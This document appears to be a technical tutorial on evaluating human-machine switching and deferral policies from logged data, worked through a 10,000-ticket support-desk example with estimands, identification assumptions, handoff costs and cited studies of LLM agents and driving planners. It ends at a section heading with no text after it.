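# Evaluating human-machine switching policies from logged trajectories

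## What a switching log shows and what it hides

Many automated systems do part of a job and leave the rest to people. A support program answers some customers and passes others to staff, and a driver-assistance system steers until the driver takes the wheel. A *switching policy* is a rule that assigns the next step of a task to the machine or the human, given everything that has happened so far. A *handoff* is a transfer of control from machine to human, and a *takeover* is a handoff that the human starts. *Deferral* is the practice of handing decisions to a human under a switching policy.

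An organisation that runs such a system will eventually want to know whether its switching policy helps, and whether a different one would help more. Trying the alternative on live tasks would answer the question directly, but that is slow and may do harm. Most organisations already have a log of past tasks that records which agent acted at each step and how each task ended. *Off-policy evaluation* uses data collected under one policy to estimate how well a different policy would perform. Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, call this a counterfactual question, because it concerns what would have happened if the other policy had been running. Most of the difficulty arises because the log shows only one course of events for each task.

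### Agents, histories and policies

*Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020) formalises the problem, with semi-autonomous driving as the test case. At each step *t* the system is in a state *s*ₜ, and a control switch *d*ₜ determines which agent acts. That agent picks an action *a*ₜ according to its own probabilities for each action in each state, and the environment moves to a new state that depends on the old state and the action. The switching policy chooses an agent based on the current state and who acted last. The best policy minimises the sum of three costs: the cost of the actions in the environment, the cost of having a given agent in control, and a cost for each change of control, since every change adds to the human's mental load. For simplicity, the paper also assumes that neither agent behaves differently because of the switching.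 This assumption is restrictive, because a person who receives only the tickets that a machine has already spoiled may well work differently from one who receives a mixture.

In a support conversation the latest message rarely contains everything that matters, so it makes sense to let the switching policy depend on the whole history. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, do this for language-model agents that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Their framework needs the recorded interactions, the assignments and the final outcomes, and no access to the agent's inner workings. The intervention in their main experiments is a review of a tool call that the agent proposes, and the reviewer is another language model, GPT-6 Luna, in place of a human. The notation carries over to handoffs with small changes:

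- *h* is the history, meaning everything on record up to the moment of a decision: the task, the earlier states and actions, the earlier switches and the current state.
- *d* equals 1 if the human acts next and 0 if the machine does.
- *Y* is the outcome at the end of the task, 1 for success and 0 for failure.
- *μ* is the logging policy, the switching policy in force during the recording. It gives control to the human after history *h* with probability *μ*(1 | *h*).
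- *π* is the target policy, the one whose performance the evaluator wants to know.
- *V*(*π*) = E[*Y*(*π*)] is the value of *π*, where *Y*(*π*) is the outcome that a task would have if *π* settled every switch in it.

A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states, hand-overs and actions in one task, together with the outcome, so a two-step task gives *s*₁, *d*₁, *a*₁, *s*₂, *d*₂, *a*₂, *Y*. *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making* (Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez, 2021) calls the logging policy the behaviour policy and the target policy the evaluation policy. The logging policy *μ* need not have been written down. If staff take over whenever they see fit, *μ* is a description of their habits. A value estimated from a log applies to the period of the log, and Agarwal and Kakade point out that it becomes a prediction only if the stream of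 tasks stays the same.

### A support desk with 10,000 tickets

For example, a support desk might handle each ticket in two steps. Of its 10,000 tickets, 60% are routine and 40% are difficult. A human who gets a ticket at step 1 keeps it to the end, and succeeds on 95% of routine tickets and 60% of difficult ones. If the machine starts, 90% of routine tickets and 50% of difficult ones are on track at step 2, and the rest are off track. The machine succeeds on 95% of on-track tickets and 10% of off-track ones. A human who takes over an off-track ticket at step 2 succeeds 40% of the time.

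The desk's logging policy hands a ticket off at step 1 with probability 0.1 if it is routine and 0.5 if it is difficult. At step 2 it never hands off a ticket that is on track, and it hands off an off-track ticket with probability 0.5. Multiplying these chances through gives the log, in expected counts:

| Path through the log | Routine tickets | of which succeed | Difficult tickets | of which succeed |
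|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human from step 1 | 600 | 570 | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Machine starts, on track, machine finishes | 4,860 | 4,617 | 1,000 | 950 |
| Machine starts, off track, human finishes | 270 | 108 | 500 | 200 |
| Machine starts, off track, machine finishes | 270 | 27 | 500 | 50 |
| All | 6,000 | 5,322 | 4,000 | 2,400 |

In total, 7,722 tickets succeed, so the value of the logging policy is 77.2%. Under a target policy that never hands off, a routine ticket succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.865 and a difficult one with probability 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.525, giving 5,190 + 2,100 = 7,290 successes, or 72.9%. This desk's deferrals therefore raise the success rate by 4.3 percentage points. We can calculate this gain only because the example assumes every probability. A real evaluator would have only the table of counts, with some random scatter, and would have to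 estimate the 72.9% from it.

### The outcome that nobody recorded

Suppose the desk passed a difficult ticket to a human at step 1, and the human solved it. The log does not show whether the machine would have solved it too. It does not contain the reply the machine would have written or what would have happened next: how the customer would have reacted, whether the ticket would have been on track at step 2, whether the desk would have handed it off then, and how it would have ended.

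The larger loss is everything that would have followed the reply. Sawarni and colleagues stress that an intervention changes the agent's later actions and the situations it meets. It can also change how many more chances to intervene arise, so they treat the number of decision points in a task as uncertain. At the support desk, for example, the 2,600 tickets that went to a human at step 1 have no step-2 switching decision, and the evaluator cannot look up, for any of them, whether the machine would have been on track.

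In their notation, *Y*ₜ(*d*; *π*) is the outcome a task would have if agent *d* acted at step *t* and the policy *π*, called the continuation policy, made every later switching decision. For the ticket above, *Y*₁(1; *μ*) equals 1 and *Y*₁(0; *μ*) is unobserved. Every ticket in the log is missing one of these two outcomes at every decision, and the effect of the decision is the difference between them.

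*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measures the value of a handoff at a given history as the expected result of handing off there, net of costs, minus the expected result of letting the machine continue. In its example, the machine has the same 0.82 risk of failure on two tasks, but a handoff would rescue only one of them, and the other is lost whoever acts next. If the machine carried on and failed at both, an evaluator could not tell from the failures which task was worth a human's time. High-risk cases were similarly mixed in the paper's experiments on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, where an idealised expert stood in for the human. Where a learned predictor put the risk of failure above 0.7, handing off was the best choice in 46% of cases and giving up was the best choice in 48%.

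Zhang and colleagues found this by replaying each task to the same point and trying every choice from there. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) used much the same method for tool-using agents. Both studies needed it because an interaction log shows only the action somebody took. Tasks can be replayed this way in simulated environments, but not with real customers.

The blank on any single ticket therefore remains, but an evaluator may not need to fill it. Parbhoo and colleagues separate the question of whether a particular patient would have recovered under another treatment from the question of whether new patients will do better under it. Answering the first question requires a model of the chance factors behind that patient's case. The value of a switching policy is an average over tasks, so other tickets can stand in for the missing outcomes. The support desk's log has 2,000 difficult tickets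 that went straight to a human and 2,000 that the machine started. One set can stand in for the other only if the two are alike in everything else that matters, and only where the logging policy made both choices at least some of the time, a condition statisticians call overlap. For example, no on-track ticket went to a human at step 2, so the log contains no evidence of how a human would do with one.

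### Running the machine silently

A simple way to recover part of what the log is missing is to have the machine draft the reply it would have sent while the human works on a ticket, without sending it. Engineers call this shadow mode. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places it after simulator tests and before a limited live trial, and describes it as a passive stage in which the new policy logs what it would have done while the existing controller still acts.

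On the support desk, silent running would add 2,600 machine drafts to the log, one for each ticket that went to a human at step 1. It would add no outcomes for those drafts, because the customer sees only the human's reply. If the machine keeps drafting at step 2, it is responding to a conversation shaped by the human's reply, which it might never have reached by itself. If its draft is equivalent to the human's reply, the customer's next message can be used for both agents, and they can be compared for one more step. Once the two replies differ, everything logged afterward follows from the human's reply alone.

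An evaluator who has the model's drafts may want to use their agreement with the human as a stand-in for performance, a substitute that driving research has often tested. An *open-loop* test gives a driving model the situations from a human's recorded drive and compares the model's plan with what the human did, much as silent running does. A *closed-loop* test lets the model drive, usually in simulation. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, explains that the open-loop test scores a policy on the states that the expert reached, while the closed-loop test scores it on the states that the policy itself brings about. *LaWanle* (2026) notes that a model in an open-loop test never receives a view that its own plan produced. A policy that imitates human driving also compounds its errors once it leaves the states that the human visited.

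*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for seven planners. It compares how far each planner's planned path was from the human's recorded path with the score the planner earned when it drove. The rank correlation was −0.36 (p = 0.43). A negative correlation is expected, since a smaller distance should go with better driving, but this one is weak, and seven planners are too few to show whether the relation is real. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for one model in a simulator. Its plans were closer to the human path in episodes that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 metres) than in episodes it completed (2.0 metres).

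Silent plans can still be informative. Wang and colleagues also examined newer open-loop scores, which ignore resemblance to the human and check whether each plan avoids collisions, stays on the road and makes progress. Across eight planners, the rank correlation between one such score and driving performance was 0.90. One planner, SafeDrive, still fell from third place on the open-loop score to fifth when it drove. They attributed this to caution, since it avoided collisions well but lost points for slowness. Checking what a draft would probably lead to is therefore more informative than checking whether the human would have written it, but it is still a prediction about events that did not happen.

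An example from outside driving is Gan (2026), *Learning to Act with Task Progress*, which trained small language models on ALFWorld using, among other things, labels for the current stage of the task. One version learned from correct labels and another from shuffled ones. Gan then gave the models recorded histories and counted how often their next action matched that of a rule-based expert (again a script, not a human). In the training run for which Gan gives both figures, the version with correct labels matched 48.4% of the time and the version with shuffled labels 49.1%. When the models acted by themselves on 116 tasks, they completed 55.2% and 31.0% respectively. On recorded histories, a wrong action counts as one mismatch and doesn't affect the next history, whereas a model acting by itself has to continue from the results of its earlier choices. An action that differs from the expert's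 may also be perfectly good, so agreement can underrate a model as well as overrate it. If a support desk found that two machines agreed with its staff equally often, it would still know very little about which one to use with customers.

### Two wrong readings of the same log

Because a switching log is missing some outcomes, people tend to interpret it in one of two ways. Both look reasonable, but on the support desk they give answers of opposite sign.

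A group comparison separates the tickets that a human received at any point from all the others. Humans received 3,370 tickets and succeeded on 2,078 (61.7%), while the machine kept 6,630 and succeeded on 5,644 (85.1%). In this comparison, handoffs appear to lower the success rate by more than 23 points.

The true gain from deferral is 4.3 points. Counting rescues would credit deferral with all 2,078 successes that humans delivered, which over 10,000 tickets is a gain of 20.8 points, nearly five times as large.

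What both readings lack is the number of those 3,370 tickets that the machine would have solved if it had kept them. In the example this number can be worked out:

| Tickets that a human received | Number | Successes in the log | Expected successes had the machine kept them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, at step 1 | 600 | 570 | 519 | 51 |
| Difficult, at step 1 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 1,050 | 150 |
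| Off track, at step 2 | 770 | 308 | 77 | 231 |
| All | 3,370 | 2,078 | 1,646 | 432 |

The 432 extra successes account for the 4.3 points. The machine would have succeeded on 1,646 of the 3,370, or 48.8%, and both readings amount to bad estimates of that rate.

The group comparison uses the machine's success rate on the tickets it kept, 85.1%, to estimate how it would have done on the tickets that were handed off. That estimate is far too high because the desk hands off mostly difficult tickets, which make up 74% of the tickets humans received and 23% of the rest. Compared with this estimate, even useful handoffs look harmful.

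Comparing tickets within each difficulty class still makes handoffs look harmful, although they help in both classes. Routine tickets that a human received succeed less often than other routine tickets (77.9% against 90.5%), and the same holds for difficult ones (56.0% against 66.7%). The reason is that every ticket handed off at step 2 was off track, while 88% of those the machine kept were on track. Whether a ticket is off track depends on what happened after the machine started, so sorting tickets by their initial difficulty cannot account for it. A human who succeeds on 40% of the off-track tickets succeeds four times as often as the machine would, but still lowers the average for the handed-off group.

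Counting rescues assumes that the machine would have failed on every ticket it handed off. Under that assumption, the machine alone would solve 56.4% of all tickets, when it actually solves 72.9%. The size of the error depends on the kind of handoff. The assumption is closer to the truth at step 2, where the machine would have failed on most of the tickets it handed off. Humans solved 308 of those, 231 more than the machine would have. The assumption is far off for routine tickets handed off at step 1, where humans solved 570 and the machine would have solved 519.

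The closed-loop experiment of Zhang and colleagues contains a version of the same overcount, with GPT-5.4, a stronger language model, in the human's place. Handing off all 300 simulated household tasks led to success on 40% of them, while a controller that handed off only 35% of the tasks succeeded on 45%. The weaker agent must therefore have completed at least 10% of the tasks alone. If the policy of always handing off also succeeded on any of those, a count of rescues would have included them even though the weaker agent could finish them without help.

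## Choosing the comparison to estimate

The support desk's gain of 4.3 points came from comparing the policy it ran with one that never hands off, over whole tickets. A manager might instead want to know whether a difficult ticket should go to a human straight away, or whether the desk would do better with no machine at all. People use "the value of deferral" for all of these, and on the same 10,000 tickets the answers range from −7.5 to +30 points. Statisticians call the exact quantity being estimated the *estimand*. An evaluator should choose it before opening the log, because the choice determines which tickets count as evidence.

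### Machine alone, human alone, current policy

An organisation that wants to know whether its staff's time is well spent on the machine's tickets should compare its policy with the machine alone, which succeeds on 72.9% of tickets. One deciding whether to use a machine at all should compare its policy with the human alone, at 81.0%. The current policy, at 77.2%, is the natural baseline once an organisation has decided to share the work and only wants a better rule for sharing it. The desk's current policy does better than the machine alone but falls 3.8 points short of the human alone, so a report that gives only one of these comparisons can make it look like a success or a failure.

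Many published evaluations leave out the machine-only baseline. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and pool 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, human and AI together did 0.53 standard deviations better than the human alone. Only 171 comparisons also included the AI alone, and in those the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. The pooled experiments differ widely, and the human checks on the agents' work were small, so the averages are weak evidence about any one switching policy. They do show that a study without a machine-only baseline can easily report a benefit from human-AI teamwork when the machine alone would have done better.

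*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) reports both baselines and how often its method defers. In a diabetes simulator, the machine's treatment policy scored 13.2, the expert policy 34.2, and the machine with deferral 36.9, deferring 40% of the time. The expert was a learned policy standing in for a clinician. In one of two studies on HIV records, deferral scored 14.8 against the expert policy's 14.1, but the margins of error overlap, so deferral may not have beaten the expert.

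### The effect of one handoff

Sawarni and colleagues define three estimands, and two of them concern a single decision. Both start from the expected difference, at a history *h*, between a task's two possible outcomes under the same continuation policy *π*:

*b*(*h*; *π*) = E[*Y*ₜ(1; *π*) − *Y*ₜ(0; *π*) | *h*]

They call this difference a *blip*. The three estimands are:

- the blip with randomised continuation, where later interventions keep following the policy that produced the data (in their experiments, a coin toss at each decision; in an ordinary log, the logging policy);
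- the blip with no-treatment continuation, where no intervention follows the present one;
- the policy gain, *V*(*π*) − *V*(*π*₀), where *π*₀ is the policy of never intervening and *π* applies from the start of the task to its end.

The policy gain also differs from both blips in that it is an average over tasks, including those in which the policy never intervenes. The blips are averages over decisions, so a task with five relevant decisions counts five times.

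For a difficult ticket at step 1, the blip can be positive, zero or negative, depending only on the continuation policy:

| Policy at step 2 | Human takes the ticket at step 1 | Machine starts | Effect of the handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand off | 60.0% | 52.5% | +7.5 points |
| Logging policy: hand off half of the off-track tickets | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0 |
| Hand off every off-track ticket | 60.0% | 67.5% | −7.5 points |

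The human's figure stays at 60% because a human who gets a ticket at step 1 keeps it. Only the machine's figure changes. Half of the difficult tickets go off track, and the chance of saving one of those is 10% if the machine keeps it, 25% under the logging policy and 40% if a human always takes over.

All three rows are correct answers to different questions. The +7.5 applies to a desk with one chance to hand off, and the −7.5 to a desk that catches every off-track ticket and must decide whether to hand off now or wait. Joshi and colleagues base their method on the second kind of choice. It compares deferring now with deferring one step later, and accounts for the deferrals that may follow in either case.

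Health researchers face the same choice in micro-randomised trials, which repeatedly randomise a small treatment, such as a message on a phone, for the same person. *Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Excursion Effects in Micro-Randomized Trials* (2024) allows later treatments either to follow the trial's own probabilities or to stop, and notes that the effect means something different in each case. When later treatments follow the trial's probabilities, the sign of the effect in a given context indicates whether treating more or less often there would improve on the trial's policy, as *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) explains. On the support desk, a human at step 1 solves 95% of routine tickets, against 88% if the machine starts and the logging policy continues. The desk would therefore gain from handing off routine tickets more often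 at step 1, but not from handing off difficult ones more often, as long as step 2 stays as it is.

The effect of an intervention can depend on earlier interventions as well as later ones. In an example from *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025), closely spaced treatments lose some of their effect because they tire the user, and the loss grows with the probability of treatment. If staff tire in the same way, a log from a desk that hands off often will understate the effect of a handoff at a desk that hands off rarely.

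### Why the effects do not add up

Multiplying the effect of a handoff in some situation by how often that situation occurs in the log can give the wrong gain for a switching policy. For off-track tickets at step 2, a human succeeds on 40% and the machine on 10%, and no later decision affects the comparison. The log contains 1,540 off-track tickets, so the product is 462 extra successes, or 4.6 percentage points over the 10,000 tickets. The true gain from handing off every off-track ticket, and no others, is 7.8 points over never handing off.

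The discrepancy comes from tickets that never reached step 2 with the machine. The logging policy sent 2,600 tickets to a human at step 1, and 1,060 of them would have gone off track if the machine had started them. The target policy leaves those tickets with the machine, so more tickets go off track under it than in the log.

The gains of separate policies can't be added together either. Handing off difficult tickets at step 1 gains 3.0 points and handing off off-track tickets at step 2 gains 7.8, but a policy that does both gains only 4.8, because it sends every difficult ticket to a human before the machine has had a chance to get it on track. In an extreme case from one of their experiments, Sawarni and colleagues look at interventions that follow an earlier intervention. A policy that intervenes only after an earlier intervention never makes the first one, so its gain is zero, however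 large the blip.

Single-step effects do sum to the value of a policy if the evaluator uses the target policy as the continuation policy and counts only the decisions where the two policies disagree. Sawarni and colleagues give the formula, which in this notation is:

*V*(*π*) = E[*Y* + Σₜ (*π*(*h*ₜ) − *d*ₜ) · *b*(*h*ₜ; *π*)]

The average is over logged tasks, and *π*(*h*ₜ) is 1 if the target policy would hand off and 0 if it would not. The formula replaces the logging policy with the target policy one decision at a time, starting from the last. Each replacement changes the expected outcome by one blip, because everything after it already follows the target policy. For the policy that hands off only off-track tickets, the sum is:

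| Where the two policies disagree | Tickets | Effect of a handoff | Change in successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log hands off a routine ticket at step 1 | 600 | +5.5 points | −33 |
| Log hands off a difficult ticket at step 1 | 2,000 | −7.5 points | +150 |
| Log leaves an off-track ticket with the machine | 770 | +30 points | +231 |

Adding these to the 7,722 successes in the log gives 8,070, or 80.7%, the correct value. The same sum gives 7,911 if we calculate the step-1 effects assuming that the logging policy continues, and 7,752 if we assume that no handoff follows. An evaluator therefore can't use single-step effects from one report to value an arbitrary policy. The section on modelling unobserved outcomes covers how to estimate the effects from data.

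### Putting a price on handoffs

By success rate alone, the desk should send every ticket to a human. That policy succeeds on 81.0%, but handing off only off-track tickets succeeds on 80.7% and uses a human on about a quarter of the tickets. To compare the two, the evaluator needs a cost per handoff. Let *c* be that cost as a fraction of the value of one success. The net value of a policy is then its success rate minus *c* times the share of tickets that it hands off. Its break-even cost against the machine alone is the gain in success rate divided by that share:

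| Policy | Success rate | Tickets handed off | Gain over machine alone | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 72.9% | 0% | – | – |
| Difficult tickets at step 1 | 75.9% | 40% | 3.0 points | 0.075 |
| Logging policy | 77.2% | 33.7% | 4.3 points | 0.128 |
| Off-track tickets at step 2 | 80.7% | 26% | 7.8 points | 0.30 |
| Human from the start | 81.0% | 100% | 8.1 points | 0.081 |

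If we deduct a tenth of a success for each handoff, handing off difficult tickets at step 1 is worse than never handing off (a net 71.9% against 72.9%), while handing off tickets that go off track nets 78.1%. A policy can also pass the break-even test and still be worse than another policy. With a deduction of 0.05, using a human from the start nets 76.0%, which is better than the machine alone but worse than the off-track policy's 79.4%. Moving from the off-track policy to a human from the start adds 0.3 points for 74 more handoffs per 100 tickets, so it is worthwhile only if the deduction per handoff is less than about 0.004 of a success.

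A fixed cost per handoff doesn't account for how long the human then works. The cost function of Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues does, because it also includes a cost for each step in control. A human who takes a ticket at step 1 works two steps, and one who takes it at step 2 works one. If the cost is charged per human step, the break-even cost falls to 0.0375 for handing off difficult tickets at step 1 and stays at 0.30 for the off-track policy.

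Published penalties need the same care with units. Zhang and colleagues subtract 0.05 for a handoff and 0.01 for each step of the task, but they score success as 1 and failure as −1, so the handoff penalty is 2.5% of the value of turning a failure into a success. *TACIT-Switch* (2026), which escalates from a cheap language model to a stronger one, fixes a budget instead of a penalty and picks the threshold that gives the most successes within it. A desk that can hand off at most 30% of its tickets could adopt the off-track policy but could not hand off all difficult tickets. Joshi and colleagues leave the penalty to domain experts and suggest a lower one for critical care than for chronic conditions.

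### Which human, and for how long

A handoff is permanent at the support desk, in TACIT-Switch, and in Zhang and colleagues' live experiment, where a stronger language model finishes the task. In other systems control returns, as in Sawarni and colleagues' main experiments, where the agent carries on after each model review. *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot whose control model calls GPT-6 Astra for help. Astra can correct the movement or give control back, and there is normally a waiting period before the next call.

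When the human can hand control back, the continuation policy affects both sides of the comparison, because the machine may need help again after the human has stepped in. For the robot, the effect of calling now includes losing the chance to call a few moments later. A task can also contain several handoffs, so the share of tasks with a handoff no longer measures how much human help a policy uses. If every handoff in the log is permanent, the log contains no cases of a machine taking over from a human, so it provides no direct evidence about a policy that hands control back.

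The organisation may not be free to choose the continuation policy either. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), the machine can get control back only if the human agrees, and the human can override the machine at any time. The switching rule includes the human's tendency to override. Where staff can take over whenever they like, estimating the effect of a handoff "with no later handoff" means evaluating a policy that the organisation could not enforce.

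The evaluator also has to specify whether the human starts the task or takes over midway. At the support desk, humans solve 60% of the difficult tickets they start and 40% of the off-track tickets they take over. The 61.7% solve rate for all handed-off tickets applies to neither case. The gap between 60% and 40% doesn't isolate the effect of arriving late, because the tickets that go off track may have been harder to begin with.

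Experiments on coding agents can separate the two, though a model also fills the human's role. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) let a cheaper model start a programming task and switched to a stronger one partway through. On the tasks where a switch took place, the cheaper Claude model alone solved 60.7%, the stronger one alone solved 79.2%, and switching midway solved 69.2%, which recovers 47% of the stronger model's advantage. For a pair of GPT models, the figure was 36%. With the Claude pair, abandoning the first model's work and starting again with the stronger one cost less than switching midway ($0.90 a task against $1.61) and solved more tasks. A support desk rarely has that option, since the customer has already read the machine's reply.

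The effect of a switch also depends on what the newcomer receives. Ganz and colleagues found that a stronger model taking over from a weaker one did better when it got the edited files without the record of how the weaker model had produced them. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) found the opposite with three models of similar size: a full record of the predecessor's work raised the share of tasks solved by 6 to 15 points compared with the files alone. The two results may be compatible, because the record did help when Ganz and colleagues had a weaker model take over from a stronger one. A record of good work is probably useful and a record of bad work misleading, but neither study shows how a person would respond to one. An estimate of what humans achieve after a handoff therefore holds for the point at which they take over and the notes they get. It may not hold if a desk changes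 its handoff notes, because that changes the intervention.

### Failure risk and intervention value

Many systems hand off when the machine looks likely to fail. The decision depends instead on the *intervention value*, the net gain from a handoff that Zhang and colleagues measure, which they write as *Q*(intervene) − *Q*(continue). Suppose the machine would fail with probability *p* if it kept the task and the human would succeed with probability *q*. Then:

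*Q*(intervene) − *Q*(continue) = *q* − *c* − (1 − *p*) = *p* + *q* − 1 − *c*

Failure risk supplies only the *p*. If humans were equally good at every task, ranking tasks by risk would also rank them by intervention value and nothing would be lost. Usually the tasks that defeat the machine are also harder for people. On the support desk, before costs:

- A routine ticket at step 1 has a failure risk of 13.5% and a human success rate of 95%, so a handoff is worth 8.5 points.
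- A difficult ticket has a failure risk of 47.5% and a human success rate of 60%, so a handoff is worth 7.5 points.

The difficult ticket is three and a half times as likely to fail, but handing it off is worth slightly less than handing off the easier one. A threshold on failure risk would still pick the difficult tickets first. Recalibrating the risk score to match observed failure rates wouldn't help because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it leaves the tickets in the same order.

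The desk can do much better by going against the risk ranking. It can send routine tickets straight to a human, let the machine start the difficult ones, and hand off any of those that go off track. This policy succeeds on 84.0% of tickets, more than the human alone, and hands off 80% of them. Compared with handing off only off-track tickets, the extra handoffs are worthwhile if the burden of each is equivalent to losing less than about 0.06 of a success.

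Evidence from social programmes is mixed on whether people at higher risk benefit more from help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that a model's predictions of how long people would claim unemployment benefits were generally unrelated to how much they gained from help. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that people at higher risk tended to benefit more in most of the five datasets it examined, though with wide margins of error. Targeting by estimated benefit had at most mixed success there, partly because benefit is hard to estimate. Risk may then be a reasonable substitute for benefit when the log contains little information about what humans achieve. An organisation may also have moral reasons to help the people in most need first, even if others would gain more, and should then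 include that priority in the outcome it measures.

Intervention value, like a blip, depends on the continuation policy. Zhang and colleagues trained their controllers on data in which "continue" meant that the weaker agent ran to the end of the task, but the live controller could choose again after every step. At the support desk, that training signal would assign +7.5 points to a step-1 handoff of a difficult ticket, so the controller would hand it off. It would succeed on 60% of those tickets, whereas letting the machine start and handing off the ones that went off track would succeed on 67.5%.

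## Checking whether the log can answer the question

After choosing a comparison, an evaluator has to check whether the log can support it, because estimation software will usually return a number even if the log contains no relevant tickets. Collecting more tickets will shrink some gaps in the log but not others, and the evaluator should look for the lasting ones before estimating anything.

### Four assumptions

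Statisticians say that a log *identifies* a quantity if unlimited data of the same kind would determine it. Sawarni and colleagues list four conditions under which a log identifies the effect of a policy. The conditions apply to handoffs as well as to the model reviews in their experiments.

*Consistency* means that if a logged ticket went through exactly the switches that the target policy would have made, its recorded outcome is the one it would have had under that policy. This requires a handoff in the log to be the same kind of event as a handoff under the target policy. It isn't if the desk has since rewritten its handoff notes, replaced its staff or updated the machine. Timing can matter too. Ganz and colleagues had a stronger GPT model take over conversations from a cheaper one, with no human involved. On a data-to-text task, the score was 49.3 after an early switch and 45.6 after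 a late one, but on a coding task the timing made little difference. A log that gives early and late handoffs the same label may therefore be combining two different interventions.

*No unrecorded reasons* for switching, a condition statisticians call sequential exchangeability, means that among tickets with the same recorded history, the choice of agent is unrelated to how the ticket would turn out under either agent. The condition fails if staff take over when a customer sounds angry and nobody records the anger, which is then an *unrecorded confounder*. Such a confounder can cause a large error in the estimated effect of a handoff. Suppose the support desk's log did not record whether a ticket was on track. At step 2, humans succeeded on 40% of the tickets they took over and the machine on 85.1% of those it kept, so a handoff would appear to lower the success rate by 45 points. In fact,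 it raises the success rate of the off-track tickets that humans take over by 30 points.

*Overlap* means that the logging policy had some chance of making every choice that the target policy would make. Evaluating the machine-alone policy requires no cases of a human taking over, since that policy never hands off. Overlap must hold for the whole task, but in a long task it can hold and still leave few logged trajectories that match the target policy. If the logging policy made each of ten switching decisions by coin toss, every sequence of choices would be possible, but only about one trajectory in 1,024 would match any given policy throughout, or about ten in a log of 10,000 tasks.

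*No interference* means that one ticket's outcome doesn't depend on how the desk handled the others. This condition fails when tickets queue for a limited number of staff, as a later section explains, or when the machine learns from tickets that humans have solved.

An evaluator can check overlap in the log itself. The other three conditions depend mainly on how the desk worked, so the evaluator has to ask the people who ran it.

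### Who decided the switch

How well a log meets these conditions depends mostly on who or what made the switching decisions:

| Who decided | Switch probabilities | What the log can identify |
|---|---|---|
| A randomised rule | Known | The value of any policy whose choices the rule sometimes made |
| A fixed threshold | Known, but always 0 or 1 | The value of the current policy, and the effect of a handoff at the threshold |
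| Staff, at their discretion | Unknown | As for a randomised rule if the log records every reason that staff had, otherwise only a range |
| Nobody (machine only or human only) | 0 or 1 | The value of that agent working alone |

The *switch probability* is the chance, given the recorded history, that the logging policy gave control to the agent who acted. When the policy uses a random number to choose who gets control, unrecorded factors cannot influence the switch, so the log meets the second condition by design.

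Staff discretion usually produces some variety, because two people may treat the same ticket differently. The evaluator then has to estimate the probabilities. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) notes that exact probabilities may be unavailable when humans produced the log, which leaves evaluators with noisy ones. If the reasons for the staff's decisions are also missing, the evaluator can only bound the answer, as a later section explains.

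Logs without any switching are of limited use for evaluating switching policies. At the support desk, a machine-only log would give 72.9% and a human-only log 81.0%, so an evaluator could compare the agents if the two periods had similar tickets. But neither log would contain a human taking over an off-track ticket, so the evaluator could not value the policy that hands off only those tickets (80.7%) or the one that also sends routine tickets straight to a human (84.0%).

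Many real logs mix random and deterministic decisions. The support desk's rule is random at step 1, but at step 2 it is random for off-track tickets and deterministic for on-track ones, so it makes sense to classify each kind of decision separately.

### Rebuilding the decisions

The audit starts by listing every decision point, meaning every moment when the desk could have handed off a ticket. Many systems record handoffs but write nothing when the machine carries on, so the evaluator has to reconstruct the missing entries. The support desk made 17,400 switching decisions, 10,000 at step 1 and 7,400 at step 2, and only 3,370 of them were handoffs. Sawarni and colleagues fix the eligibility criteria in advance, and in one experiment they count several tool calls proposed in the same turn as a single decision. Each entry should contain only information available to the system at the time.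 If the difficulty label comes from the person who closed the ticket, it doesn't belong in the history at step 1.

Unfinished tickets need attention at this stage too. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* that when trajectories break off early, value estimates stay unbiased if the reason for the break is ignorable, but can be biased if it is related to what is missing. Suppose half of the customers whom the machine failed gave up without closing their ticket, and the desk's export left those tickets out. The machine's success rate on the tickets it kept would then appear to be 92.0% instead of 85.1%.

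The evaluator next needs to recover the switch probabilities. If software made the decisions, the evaluator may be able to find the old rule and rerun it on the recorded histories. Otherwise, the evaluator has to estimate the probabilities from the log. At the support desk, humans received 600 of 6,000 routine tickets and 2,000 of 4,000 difficult ones at step 1, so the estimates are 0.1 and 0.5, which match the true probabilities.

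Evaluators usually check estimates like these for calibration, meaning that about 20% of decisions with an estimated handoff probability of 20% were handoffs. Calibration alone is weak evidence that the estimates are good enough to evaluate a policy. An evaluator who ignored difficulty would estimate a probability of 26% for every ticket at step 1, which is perfectly calibrated because the desk handed off 26% of all tickets. But the evaluator would then be treating the 2,600 tickets that humans received as a random sample of all tickets. Humans solved 68.1% of those 2,600, so the evaluator would put the value of the human-alone policy at 68.1%, when its true value is 81.0%.

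### A health coach with unrecorded probabilities

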